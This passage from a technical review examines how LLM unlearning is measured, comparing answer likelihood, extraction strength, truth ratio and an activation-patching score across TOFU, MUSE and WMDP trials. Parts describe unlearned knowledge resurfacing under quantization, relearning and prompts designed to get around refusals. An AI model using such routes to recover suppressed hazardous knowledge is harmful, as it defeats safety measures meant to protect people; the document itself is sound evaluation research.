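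The gradient at a single position can explain only the first stage, because it never lowers the logit of an alternative. The second stage probably comes from the shared weights, through which lowering the logits of the reference tokens in hundreds of answers can also lower the logits of the tokens that replaced them. This would also fit the late fall of the high band under gradient ascent.

A Gemma-2 model with 2 billion parameters behaved differently. Before unlearning, it put nearly all of the probability on one token, and afterwards it spread the probability more evenly over random ones. The gradient can also produce this result, because when no alternative has a clear lead, many rise by similar small amounts. A memorized fact is therefore more likely to return in other words if the model already had a good second wording.

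The plots illustrate this contrast but don't establish its cause, because the two models also differ in size and family. Xu and colleagues don't report how often the second-ranked token became the top-ranked one, or how often it led to an answer that revealed the private detail.

### When a similar answer is not a leak

Similarity to the reference answer can come from the question itself. The appendix to Li and colleagues' paper lists seven more replies given after NPO as examples of knowledge that survived in reworded form, but some are more convincing than others.

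| Question about | Score | What the reply shares with the reference answer | Other possible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei-Jun Chen's work | 0.29 | Taipei and sustainability | Both are in the question |
| Kalkidan Abera's book | 0.31 | The effect of diets on health | The title is in the question |
| Jad Ambrose Al-Shamary's work | 0.27 | The influence of Baghdad | Baghdad is in the question |
| Rajeev Majumdar's settings | 0.15 | A South Asian setting (India) | A guess from the name |
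| Xin Lee Williams's early life | 0.29 | Beijing | A guess, as the question says China |
| Aysha Al-Hashim's translations | 0.37 | Arabic, French and Spanish | A guess, though all three match |
| Another book by Xin Lee Williams | 0.17 | The title "The Village That Vanished" | None that is likely |

The book title is the clearest leak, but its score is the second lowest of the seven. The overlap for that reply was 0.36, below the roughly 0.4 that Pang and colleagues found for retain models on TOFU's smaller 1% task. An evaluator relying on either the score or the overlap would have counted this fact as forgotten.

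Even the English example is uncertain, because a model that knows nothing about Hsiao Yun-Hwa might guess English when asked in English. The paper doesn't print a retain model's answer to this question or to the seven others, so readers can't check which replies go beyond guessing. Reworded answers are common after NPO, but it is less clear how many reveal something the model learned from the forget set.

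The judge model's instructions are also inconsistent. They define a score of 5 as both "identical meaning" to the reference answer and success at unlearning. The comparison of bands treats high ratings as a sign of similar answers, but in a later comparison of unlearning methods, Li and colleagues interpret them as better forgetting. These readings of the same instructions contradict each other, and the paper doesn't mention reversing the scale. Until this is clarified, the later comparison can't show which methods prevent leaks. The paper cites earlier research on how well judge models agree with people, but doesn't report having human readers check these answers.

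The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models and data. The Llama 3 models have between 1 and 8 billion parameters. (The paper attributes the same three NPO replies, word for word, to both the 1-billion and the 8-billion model, so at least one label may be wrong.) Unlike TOFU's invented facts, facts about real people are worded differently across many texts, so a model may already have several likely ways to state them. Squeezing could then be stronger than on TOFU, but these experiments did not test that.

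### Suppressing the likely alternatives too

If suppressing one answer makes its rewordings more likely, a natural remedy is to suppress the rewordings too. Li and colleagues propose two ways to do this, and call both "bootstrapping" because they use the model's own predictions as extra material to forget.

The token version, BS-T, spreads the forgetting loss over several tokens at each position. The reference token gets a weight of 1 − λ, and the model's most likely tokens share the remaining λ in proportion to their current probabilities. In the sequence version, BS-S, the model generates several complete answers to each forget-set question, and training suppresses these along with the reference answer. BS-S resembles RULE, which adds leaking answers to the forget set, but BS-S adds the sampled answers whether or not they are true.

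The gradient raises a doubt about BS-T. With the loss that the paper states, the logit of an alternative among the most likely tokens changes by

Δz_k = ηp_k(1 − λ/P)

where P is the total probability of those most likely tokens. (The paper's theorem and its proof disagree on the sign of the added term, because the proof uses the loss for ordinary training.) For the 8-billion-parameter model on the 10% task, Li and colleagues chose λ = 0.2 and the ten most likely tokens. The logits of the alternatives then fall only if those ten tokens hold less than 20% of the probability between them.

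For a memorized answer, they usually hold nearly all of the probability. With P = 1, every logit change is 0.8 times the change under gradient ascent. In the four-token example, BS-T would follow the same path as gradient ascent in smaller steps, and "She" would still become the most likely token.

Li and colleagues' plots nevertheless show both the reference answer and the high band falling steadily under BS-T. The one-position calculation doesn't explain this, so the cause may again be the shared weights, or positions where the model is less certain. Under BS-S, the high band is expected to fall because training acts directly on answers of that kind.

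On TOFU, the paper measures forgetting by the harmonic mean of four values: one minus extraction strength, exact memorization, paraphrased probability and truth ratio. Utility combines performance on other data with a check for gibberish. The results for the 10% task include these:

| Model | Forgetting, 1B | Utility, 1B | Forgetting, 8B | Utility, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain model | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
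| NPO | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| BS-T | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| BS-S | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

NPO already matches the retain model's forgetting score at both model sizes. The score therefore doesn't reflect the rewordings that motivated the new methods, and BS-S's advantage in this table is mostly in utility. On the 1% task, which left more room for improvement, BS-S scored 0.37 for forgetting on the larger model, compared with 0.31 for NPO and 0.53 for the retain model.

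An ablation by Li and colleagues comes closer to testing the remedy itself by using NPO's loss inside BS-S. The combined score for forgetting and utility was 0.63, the same as for NPO alone. Adding the model's own answers to the forget set therefore brought no measurable gain for NPO, even though Li and colleagues had set out to prevent the rewordings it produces. On the biology questions of WMDP, BS-S reduced accuracy to 26% and NPO to 27%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing, but BS-S kept more general knowledge (54% versus 44% on the multiple-choice test MMLU).

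When asked about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language, the BS-T model replied that she writes mostly in the Taiwanese dialect, which is fluent but false, much like a guess from a retain model. The BS-S model produced a long sentence that included "translation agony-the-force-is-with-hers-win linguistic language". It did not reveal the fact, partly because its language had deteriorated.

In ReLearn, Xu and colleagues choose where the probability goes by training the model, without reversed gradients, to give vague but relevant answers to many versions of each forget-set question. On KnowUnDo, the Llama-2 model's answers scored 4.94 out of 5 for fluency, and 88% of them counted as forgotten. A retain model would be more likely to invent an email address than to answer vaguely, so ReLearn doesn't reproduce the retain model either.

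### Scores below the retain model's

Nothing in gradient ascent stops it at the retain model's score, because its push on a reference token grows as the token becomes less likely. Weighted gradient ascent, which Li and colleagues also tested, multiplies each token's loss by a power of the token's current probability, so the push fades as that token becomes less likely. NPO also makes the push fade, but for whole answers rather than individual tokens.

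A score far below the retain model's means that unlearning has also suppressed predictable wording. The model relies on the same words, and many of the same weights, for answers it was not meant to forget. After gradient ascent, Li and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.00 to "Athens" as the location of the Acropolis and to "Haruki Murakami" as the author of *Norwegian Wood*. It answered both questions by repeating the word "always".

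Measures based on the generated text can reward this too. Xu and colleagues count an answer as forgotten if it contains fewer than 30% of the key names and details in the reference answer, or if a classifier labels it as contradicting the reference. Their Llama-2 model trained with gradient ascent and ordinary training on the retain set often answered with "at at at". It had a perfect forgetting rate of 1.00 but a fluency of only 1.01 out of 5. One such answer had a perplexity of 1.22, or a normalized probability of 0.82, so much of the probability had moved to a repeated word.

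A general benchmark may miss such damage. Three volunteers gave this type of model 1.02 out of 5 for fluency, but its accuracy on MMLU fell only from 45.2% to 44.2%. A model that produces gibberish may also still retain the facts. When Xu and colleagues switched the model's weights to a different 16-bit number format, the forgetting rate fell by 9.7% for gradient ascent and by 18.2% for NPO, and some answers revealed private details again.

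The results for the Harry Potter books in MUSE show how the choice of target changes the conclusion. Li and colleagues measured how much the models' answers to factual questions about the books overlapped with the correct ones. The retain model scored 0.30, BS-S 0.00 and SimNPO 0.30. They describe BS-S's forgetting as complete and SimNPO's as far from complete. But SimNPO almost exactly matched the retain model on these questions, although it still reproduced somewhat more of the books' text (0.22 against 0.14). BS-S was well below the retain model on both measures, and its overlap on questions about the retain set was 0.39, compared with 0.60 for SimNPO and 0.69 for the retain model.

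A low score can also come from refusal training, which hardly affected general utility in Belieni and colleagues' experiments. Scoring a few unrelated facts before and after unlearning helps to distinguish refusal from collapse. The probability of an unrelated answer such as "Athens" should stay about the same if the model refuses only questions about the forgotten authors, but it drops sharply if the model has collapsed.

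## Trials on models whose knowledge is known

There is no direct way to check what a model still knows after unlearning, so nobody can confirm that a low answer probability means it has forgotten the answer. Dorna and colleagues avoided this problem by training the test models themselves. Thirty had learned the facts in the forget set and thirty had not, so the researchers knew in advance which models should score higher.

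### Sixty models with and without the facts

The trial used TOFU's 10% task (400 questions about twenty authors) and a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters. All sixty models learned about the other 180 authors. They differed in what else they trained on:

| Additional training data | Contains the forget-set facts? |
|---|---|
| The original question-answer pairs | Yes |
| The same questions with reworded answers | Yes |
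| A Wikipedia-style biography of each of the twenty authors | Yes |
| None | No |
| The original questions with wrong answers | No |
| Biographies of real celebrities | No |

For each of these six datasets, Dorna and colleagues trained models at five learning rates (which set the size of each training step) and saved each one after five and ten passes through the data. A much larger Llama model generated the reworded and wrong answers, and Google's Gemini generated the authors' biographies from the original pairs.

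This variety makes the trial hard for a likelihood score. A model trained only on the biographies has learned where an author was born but was never trained on the reference answer. A model trained on wrong answers has learned none of the facts, but its training data included the questions and probably much of the stock wording.

Dorna and colleagues computed twelve metrics for every model and measured how well each metric separates the two groups:

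faithfulness = AUC = P(a model with the facts scores higher than a model without them)

AUC stands for "area under the curve". It is 1 if every model with the facts scores above every model without them, and 0.5 if the metric does no better than chance. The table also shows two robustness results, explained below. All values run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning |
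|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized answer probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Loss-based membership test | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Thirty models in each group make 900 pairs of one model with the facts and one without. An AUC of 0.82 means the normalized answer probability puts about 18% of these pairs, or roughly 160, in the wrong order. Paraphrased probability misorders 29% and extraction strength 8%.

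With only sixty models, the 0.82 has a standard error of about 0.055 by a standard formula, so its small lead over ROUGE is little evidence of a real difference. The gap to extraction strength is more convincing because both metrics were tested on the same models, but a different set of models could easily change its size.

### Why answer probability misorders models

The dilution effect could cause many of these errors. Suppose only one token of a twenty-token answer contains the fact. A model that learned the fact from a biography might give that token a probability of 0.6 and the other nineteen 0.65 each, because it would have worded the sentence differently. A model trained on wrong answers with the same wording might give the fact 0.001 and the other tokens 0.95 each. The model without the fact then gets the higher normalized score, 0.67 against 0.65.

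Two other metrics in the trial support this explanation, because they start from the same kind of probability but add a comparison. Dorna and colleagues' version of the truth ratio is

p(reworded true answer) / [p(reworded true answer) + p(false answer)]

The false answer has a similar structure, so much of the effect of predictable wording cancels out. The paraphrased probability had a faithfulness of only 0.71 by itself, but the ratio reached 0.95. (The trial may favor the ratio somewhat, since a third of the models without the facts had trained on false answers and would tend to prefer them.)

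A membership test predicts whether a text was in the training data. The loss-based version compares the model's log-loss on the forget set and on similar questions absent from its training data. Dorna and colleagues made these questions by rerunning TOFU's original generation procedure. Log-loss contains the same information as the normalized probability, yet the comparison raised faithfulness from 0.82 to 0.93. Both results suggest that the token probabilities reflect the knowledge, and that the plain score captures less of it because it has no baseline.

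### Stress tests on unlearned models

None of the sixty models had gone through unlearning. For the robustness tests, Dorna and colleagues used eight methods to produce about 400 unlearned models, then altered them in two ways. For each metric, they used only models that had lost no more than 20% of their utility and scored below the metric's cutoff, the value that best separated the two groups in the faithfulness trial. An evaluator using that metric would therefore have accepted these models as successful.

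Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, usually to save memory. With 4 bits there are only sixteen possible values per block of weights, and rounding to the nearest one can cancel a small change that unlearning made. The metric's score is

Q = min(score before quantization / score after quantization, 1)

Q falls below 1 only if the model seems to know more after quantization. (The paper prints the fraction the other way up, which would leave such a rise unpenalized. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* gives it in the order used here, which also fits the original description.)

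For relearning, Dorna and colleagues trained each unlearned model on the full forget set for one pass, and did the same with a retain model. The metric's score is

R = min(rise in the retain model's score / rise in the unlearned model's score, 1)

If the unlearned model gains much more than a model learning the facts for the first time, it probably still had some of them, which the metric did not detect.

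The ratio of 0.60 for answer probability corresponds to a rise from 0.30 to 0.50 after quantization. A rise from 0.03 to 0.05 gives the same ratio, but at those levels the model would almost never sample a twenty-token answer, before or after quantization. The ratio of 0.70 for relearning corresponds to a gain of 0.50 for the unlearned model and 0.35 for the retain model.

Exact memorization and extraction strength are much more robust to quantization, but this may be partly because they change only when a different token ranks first. If an answer token's probability recovers from 0.001 to 0.30 while a rival's stays at 0.40, exact memorization doesn't change, so the formula counts it as robust even though the model is closer to stating the fact.

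Dorna and colleagues note that a metric with a constant value would be perfectly robust but useless, so they combine faithfulness and robustness in a harmonic mean, which is low if either value is low. Extraction strength scores highest at 0.85, followed by exact memorization at 0.80. Answer probability scores 0.72 and paraphrased probability 0.73, which shows how much the 0.98 for relearning makes up for misordering nearly three pairs in ten.

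### A repeat with 150 unlearned models

In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo repeated the trial in 2026 with 20 metrics and 150 unlearned models. They used the same base model, forget set and eight unlearning methods.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized answer probability | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.642 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.707 | 0.853 | 0.899 |
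| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 |
| Exact memorization | 0.817 | 0.984 | 0.605 |
| ROUGE | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 |
| Loss-based membership test | 0.902 | 0.935 | 0.519 |

Answer probability had almost the same faithfulness score as in the first trial. The score for exact memorization fell from 0.90 to about the same level as answer probability, so its earlier lead may not be reliable. Extraction strength kept most of its lead.

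The large change is in quantization, where answer probability rose from 0.60 to 0.924. Lee, Kim and Jo had changed the formula, because the original one ignores falls. Quantization can make a model write worse, which lowers ROUGE even if the model's knowledge is the same, and the old formula still gives ROUGE full marks. Their version penalizes a change in either direction:

Q = 1 − |after − before| / (after + before)

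R = 1 − |U − T| / (|U| + |T|)

Here U is the rise in the unlearned model's score during relearning and T is the rise in the retain model's.

The new formula is more lenient towards rises. If x is the old ratio, before divided by after, and is below 1, then

Q = 2x / (1 + x)

A ratio of 0.60 becomes 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. A group of models with an average ratio of 0.60 can't average more than 0.75 either, because the curve flattens as x grows, and any models whose scores fell would only lower the average. The new formula alone therefore can't explain a rise from 0.60 to 0.924. A score of 0.924 implies an average of at least 0.86 under the old formula.

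The loss-based membership test confirms this. Its old value of 0.48 could have become at most 0.65, but Lee, Kim and Jo report 0.935.

The choice of unlearned models is a more likely cause. Dorna and colleagues ran the quantization test only on models unlearned at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, because quantization reverses unlearning most easily when the weights have changed little. Only a third of the 150 models in the repeat used that rate, and the rest used rates two to thirty times as high. The cutoff for successful forgetting may also have removed some of the 10⁻⁵ models. If this explanation is right, 0.60 is the result for answer probability on the models most vulnerable to quantization, and 0.924 is the result on a more typical mixture. Rerunning the new formula on the 10⁻⁵ models alone would show whether it is right.

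The relearning results don't conflict in this way. Under the new formula, an old score of 0.70 could become anything up to 0.82, and the score in the repeat was 0.642. The new formula also penalizes unlearned models that relearn more slowly than the retain model, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean they relearned faster.

### Testing the model's internal states

Lee, Kim and Jo's own metric, the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), had the best results in the repeat. It uses activation patching to copy internal values from one model into another while the second model processes a text, and measures how the output changes.

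A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes the next a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. UDS compares the original model that learned everything, the retain model and the unlearned model. GPT-5.2 first marks the words in each reference answer that state the fact, such as "Historical Fiction". The evaluator then runs the original model with teacher forcing and records the log-probability of those words.

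Next, the evaluator takes the retain model's hidden states at one layer and inserts them into the original model at the positions that predict the marked words. The original model's remaining layers then run on the inserted states. If the log-probability drops, the original model had information about the fact at that layer, and the retain model lacks it. The evaluator repeats this for every layer and keeps the layers where the drop exceeds 0.05.

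The same procedure with the unlearned model's hidden states gives a second set of drops. If the unlearned model has lost the fact, its hidden states should cause as large a drop as the retain model's. If it still has the fact, the original model can read it from the inserted states and the drop is small. With D for the drop at a layer,

UDS = Σ D_retain × clip(D_unlearned / D_retain, 0, 1) / Σ D_retain

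where "clip" replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Suppose two layers count, with drops of 0.4 and 1.6 for the retain model and 0.1 and 0.8 for the unlearned model. The ratios are 0.25 and 0.5, and UDS is (0.1 + 0.8)/2.0 = 0.45. A score of 0 means that the fact is intact and 1 means that it is as absent as in the retain model.

UDS had a faithfulness of 0.971, with 0.968 for quantization and 0.900 for relearning. It misordered about 3% of the pairs, compared with 18% for answer probability. Unlike answer probability, UDS scores only the words that carry the fact, compares the result with a retain model, and examines the hidden states. But the trial didn't include a version of answer probability with the first two changes, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from examining the hidden states.

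One of the paper's examples suggests that the simpler changes matter. After preference training towards refusals, a model received a UDS of 0.209 for the answer "historical fiction", meaning that most of the fact was still there. At the last layer, the drop was 0.436 with the unlearned model's states, a 35% fall in the normalized probability of those words, and 1.713 with the retain model's, an 82% fall. Only the output step remains after that layer, so patching there is close to reading the model's ordinary prediction. Scoring these words by teacher forcing and comparing the result with a retain model would therefore probably have revealed the remaining knowledge too.

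The same example does show an advantage over a simpler internal test, the logit lens, which converts each layer's hidden states directly into token probabilities. The logit lens gave a score of 0.801, which looks like successful erasure. Lee, Kim and Jo explain that unlearning can change how a layer represents a fact, so that a fixed conversion no longer finds it but the original model's later layers still can. Across all sixty models, the logit lens had a faithfulness of 0.927.

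UDS also gives a score for each question. In one model trained to say "I don't know", the average score was 0.624 for yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 for names, titles and other details. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that "I don't know" negates a yes-or-no answer and therefore changes deeper layers. A simpler explanation is that "Yes" is the first word of its answer, where the refusal would begin. For other questions, teacher forcing supplies the opening of the correct sentence, and refusal training has little effect on the words that follow.

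The main practical obstacle is that UDS needs a retain model to find the relevant layers and set the scale. Without one, an evaluator can still average the drops from the unlearned model's hidden states. This average ranked the 150 models almost exactly as UDS did (a rank correlation of 0.994), but it has no fixed value that means "forgotten". UDS also can't detect overshooting, because it gives a perfect score to any drop larger than the retain model's.

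### A trial with images

In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) ran a similar trial in October 2026 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Their test data, MLLMU, is a set of profiles of people with pictures. Answer probability scored much higher than in the text trials, with 0.924 for faithfulness and 0.853 for robustness (the harmonic mean of 0.928 for quantization and 0.789 for relearning). BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a generated answer shares with the reference, had the highest overall score.

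Much of the difference in quantization probably comes from the formula. Dorna and colleagues take the ratio of scores that measure remaining knowledge. Chen and colleagues first reverse the scale so that higher values mean better forgetting, then divide the score after quantization by the score before it.

| Answer probability before and after quantization | Dorna and colleagues' ratio | Ratio on the reversed scale |
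|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50/0.70 = 0.71 |
| 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.95/0.97 = 0.98 |

The same behavior therefore gets a higher robustness score in the image trial, especially when the probability is low. The relearning formula uses differences, so reversing the scale doesn't affect it, and the 0.789 is easier to compare with the earlier 0.70.

The metric's higher faithfulness in the image trial may come from the training data. In the text trial, only one of the three datasets with the facts contained the reference answers word for word. The published instructions for the image trial call for rewording the questions but not the answers, and a separate dataset expands the answers. Two of the three datasets with the facts therefore seem to contain the exact string that the metric scores. Most models that knew the facts in this trial had memorized that string, which a likelihood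 score is good at detecting.

The other probability-based metrics fit this explanation. The truth ratio and the loss-based membership test each had a faithfulness score of 0.81, well below that of plain answer probability. This order is the reverse of the one in both text trials. The comparisons these two metrics make help when a metric must separate the fact from its wording, but here the wording itself was a good sign of the knowledge.

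The gap between 0.924 and 0.82 could also be partly due to chance. If each training run contributed one model, the six datasets and five learning rates would give thirty models, half as many as in the text trial. The standard error of the 0.924 would then be about 0.05, and the gap would be less than 1.5 times its standard error.

### An earlier test based on correlation

Before these trials, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) had recommended extraction strength over likelihood in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*. They compared five metrics, including perplexity, ROUGE and exact memorization, on models unlearned with four methods.

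Wang and colleagues stress-tested the metrics by trying to bring the removed knowledge back or disturb its measurement. They used prompts designed to get around refusals, read predictions from the model's middle layers, retrained the model briefly, and replaced 5% of the tokens in the scored text with random ones. They expected the scores to change, so they checked whether each metric's scores before an attack correlated with those after it. A strong correlation means that the attack mostly preserved the ranking of the models. Extraction strength was the most reliable metric overall, and its advantage was clearest in the retraining and middle-layer tests.

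This criterion is weaker than a comparison with models whose knowledge is known. If an attack tripled every model's score, the scores before and after would correlate perfectly, even though every model would have revealed knowledge that the first measurement missed. A metric could also rank models consistently by something other than knowledge, such as how closely they follow a sentence template. Dorna and colleagues added the faithfulness trial partly for this reason, and extraction strength did well there too. Its success in both tests is better evidence for it than either result alone.

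### Limits of the trials

The models with and without the facts are extreme cases, having learned either all 400 forget-set facts or none. Unlearned models usually fall in between, and a metric that separates the extremes may still be poor at telling a model that kept half of the facts from one that kept a tenth. Lee, Kim and Jo tested UDS on retain models trained without 10% or 50% of the forget set, and found scores of 0.153 and 0.496. They didn't report the same test for answer probability.

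Each comparison also uses a model's average over the whole forget set, so an AUC of 0.82 doesn't measure accuracy on individual facts. None of these trials measured that accuracy, which could be much worse because errors on single questions can cancel in an average over 400 of them.

Even a perfect ordering does not solve the problem of overshooting. Dorna and colleagues also ranked the unlearning methods, using a forgetting score with no target value. The retain model scored 0.31 on it, and GradDiff scored 0.97. When they combined this score with utility alone, GradDiff came first with 0.87. By the same formula, the retain model would score 0.47 and rank below six of the eight methods. When they added a comparison with the retain model's membership-test results, GradDiff fell to last place.

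The text trials used a single 1-billion-parameter model and facts about invented authors, and Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that such benchmarks may not reflect realistic learning or unlearning. Real facts appear in training data in many wordings, so there may be no single memorized string for the metric to detect. This would probably lower the faithfulness of answer probability, but nobody has tested it on models whose knowledge is known.

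The robustness scores are also hard to interpret. If the answer probability rises after quantization, the first measurement may have missed hidden knowledge, or it may have been accurate and quantization then changed the model. Wang and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell a weakness of the metric from a weakness of the unlearning method. They try to reduce this problem by averaging over different models and methods, but if most methods only suppress facts, even an accurate measure of current behavior will look unstable.

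Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some tests put new information into the model, so they may teach the facts again instead of revealing what remained. This objection could well apply to the relearning test in Dorna and colleagues' trial, which trains the model on all 400 forget-set answers. The comparison with the retain model partly guards against this problem, because the retain model gets the same training and the formula compares only the gains.

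That comparison is fair only if both models start with similar answer probabilities. Suppose the retain model's answer probability rises from 0.43 to 0.60, while that of an unlearned model that overshot rises from 0.10 to 0.60. The gains are 0.17 and 0.50, so R is 0.34. This looks like strong evidence of hidden knowledge, even though both models end at the same level and the unlearned model may only have recovered ordinary wording that the retain model never lost.

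A stricter test would retrain the models on related text that doesn't contain the answers, then score them on questions left out of the retraining. Chen and colleagues describe this design for comparing unlearning methods, but when they tested the metrics, they retrained the models on forget-set examples, much as Dorna and colleagues had done.

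## Comparisons of answer likelihood with performance on hazardous-knowledge and reasoning tests

The TOFU trials compared each metric with what a model had been trained on. A metric can also be compared with what the model can do, such as choosing the right answer on a knowledge test or solving a mathematics problem. If answer likelihood tracks ability, it should rise and fall with test performance during unlearning.

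### Three ways to score a question about hazardous knowledge

WMDP, a 2024 multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, has four options per question. Evaluators usually score such tests by showing the model the question with all its options and comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token. The model gets the question right if the correct letter is the most probable of the four.

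This ranks the letters but ignores how probable they are, as an invented example shows.

| | A | B (correct) | C | D | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| After unlearning | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.992 |

The model gets the question right both times, even though the probability of B has fallen by a factor of 175 and sampling would almost never produce a letter. A small drop can also change the answer from right to wrong, for example if B falls from 0.40 to 0.35 while A rises from 0.30 to 0.36.

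A model with no hazardous knowledge could score well above the 25% expected from random guessing on a letter test, so 25% may not be the right target for forgetting. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data filtered to remove text about dual-use biology. The filtered models are close to retain models for this knowledge, but not exact, because the filter was deliberately broad and removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The researchers compared them with an unfiltered model treated with circuit breaking, which, like RMU, changes the internal activations that hazardous text produces.

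The evaluation used two question formats. The letter test had 868 questions and excluded those that three other language models could guess from the options alone. The other format, called cloze, had 1,076 questions and never showed the model the options. The evaluator computed the length-corrected perplexity of each option's text separately and took the option with the lowest value as the model's answer.

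If the correction is per token, this perplexity is 1/S, so the cloze test uses the same quantity as the forget-set score. But the cloze test, too, only ranks the answers. If unlearning lowers S from 0.40 to 0.04 for the true answer and from 0.30 to 0.03 for the best wrong one, the forget-set score falls tenfold but the cloze result doesn't change.

Circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores than filtering on the letter test, but filtering gave slightly lower scores on the cloze test, where the filtered models did no better than chance.

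O'Brien and colleagues also tested the models with a passage containing the answer in the prompt. The filtered models then answered well, but the models with circuit breaking did not. Circuit breaking had impaired the models' ability to use information about the topic even when the prompt supplied it, so a low letter score after this treatment may reflect that impairment rather than missing knowledge.

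In the other experiment, a relearning test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly lost its effect, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The filtered models should have improved too if the articles had taught the answers, so the result is good evidence that circuit breaking had suppressed knowledge that was still in the weights.

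An evaluator can also let the model write its own answer, as Reisizadeh and colleagues did for WMDP. No study yet seems to have compared letters, option texts and free answers on the same hazardous questions and unlearned models.

### The same models under several measures

In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) come close to such a comparison, but with harmless questions. They are concerned that unlearning damages answers to harmless questions near the forgotten topic. In one example, a model treated with RMU correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but wrote "This is a saaaa" when the prompt began with a note about a biosecurity review. Their method, RA², steers the activations of forget-set text towards those of ordinary retained text instead of towards RMU's random vectors.

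Two tests are built from the general benchmark MMLU. One replaces an answer option with a term from the forgotten domain, and the other puts a WMDP question before the MMLU question. Only the answer to the harmless MMLU question is scored. The model should keep this knowledge, so a low score means damage, not successful forgetting.

For 500 questions from each test, Ling and colleagues computed the log-likelihood of the full correct answer, including both its letter and text. They also generated answers with greedy decoding and measured their ROUGE-L overlap with the correct text. The letter accuracies below are averages over ten training runs from a separate experiment with Zephyr-7B. RMU-LAT adds adversarial training to RMU. Overlap and accuracy are percentages.

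| Model | Changed option: log-likelihood | Overlap | Letter accuracy | WMDP question first: log-likelihood | Overlap | Letter accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −3.5 | 15.0 | 61.1 | −11.0 | 27.9 | 55.9 |
| RA² | −8.2 | 16.2 | 56.9 | −11.0 | 21.0 | 42.2 |
| RMU | −8.3 | 15.3 | 52.6 | −14.7 | 18.1 | 29.5 |
| RMU-LAT | −39.8 | 9.9 | 46.7 | −95.4 | 5.5 | 24.5 |
| Gradient ascent | −435.9 | 0.0 | 26.2 | −472.3 | 0.0 | 25.6 |
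| GradDiff | −673.0 | 0.0 | 47.3 | −758.0 | 0.0 | 27.1 |

The paper also gives word-normalized perplexity, which ranges from 1.58 for the original model to about 8 × 10³⁷ for GradDiff on the changed-option test. Perplexity adds no independent evidence here, because all the models are scored on the same answers, which average about 7.7 words. It is therefore exp(−log-likelihood/7.7) and must rank the models in the same order as log-likelihood.

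The unlearning methods rank in the same order by likelihood and by generated text. In both tests, RA² comes first, followed by RMU and RMU-LAT. Gradient ascent and GradDiff come last, and their output was always empty, extremely short or highly repetitive. Their log-likelihoods differ by more than 200, but this gap has no practical meaning because neither model could write an answer.

The methods rank differently by letter accuracy. GradDiff had the lowest likelihood on the changed-option test, but it chose the right letter 47.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for gradient ascent. The gap was similar on another base model, Qwen3-8B (49.2% against 31.7%). A model can therefore lose the ability to write an answer and still rank the letters better than chance.

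GradDiff's narrow lead over RMU-LAT in that test is less meaningful because GradDiff's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points across training runs, and RMU-LAT was ahead on Qwen3-8B. The paper also doesn't name the base model used for the likelihood and generation results, so small differences between those results and the letter accuracies can't be interpreted.

Some damage also didn't show up in the log-likelihood. With a WMDP question first, RA² had almost the same log-likelihood as the original model (−11.00 against −10.99). But its overlap with the correct answers was 21.0%, compared with 27.9% for the original, and its letter accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 55.9%. Gains on some answers may have cancelled losses on others in the average. A wrong option can also become more likely than the correct answer while the correct answer's likelihood stays the same.

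Overlap can also miss differences between models. On the changed-option test, RMU and the original model had almost the same overlap, although RMU did worse on the other two measures. The original model's overlap was only 15.0% despite a letter accuracy of 61.1%, so overlap was probably a poor measure of correct answers on this test.

These results show that a very low likelihood can reveal a collapsed model, but smaller differences in likelihood don't reliably track accuracy. They don't show how well either measure detects forgetting, because every scored answer was one the model should have kept. On WMDP's biology questions, all five methods reduced Zephyr's letter accuracy from 63.7% to between 27% and 31%. These scores are similar partly because Ling and colleagues chose settings that made forgetting comparable. The results also show that models with nearly the same WMDP accuracy can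 behave very differently elsewhere.

### Worked solutions and final answers

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before answering. The final answer may then be only a few tokens long, and a model can lose the ability to work it out even if those tokens don't become less likely.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, found such a case in mathematics. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked problems, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program verified as correct. Next, they used gradient ascent to make it forget how to solve 150 problems in geometry, number theory, and counting and probability. One version updated all the weights, while their own method, MAST, updated only 96 of the 112 weight matrices in the attention layers, which pass information between tokens.

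For each problem, they measured how the average log-probability per token changed for the worked solution and for the final answer.

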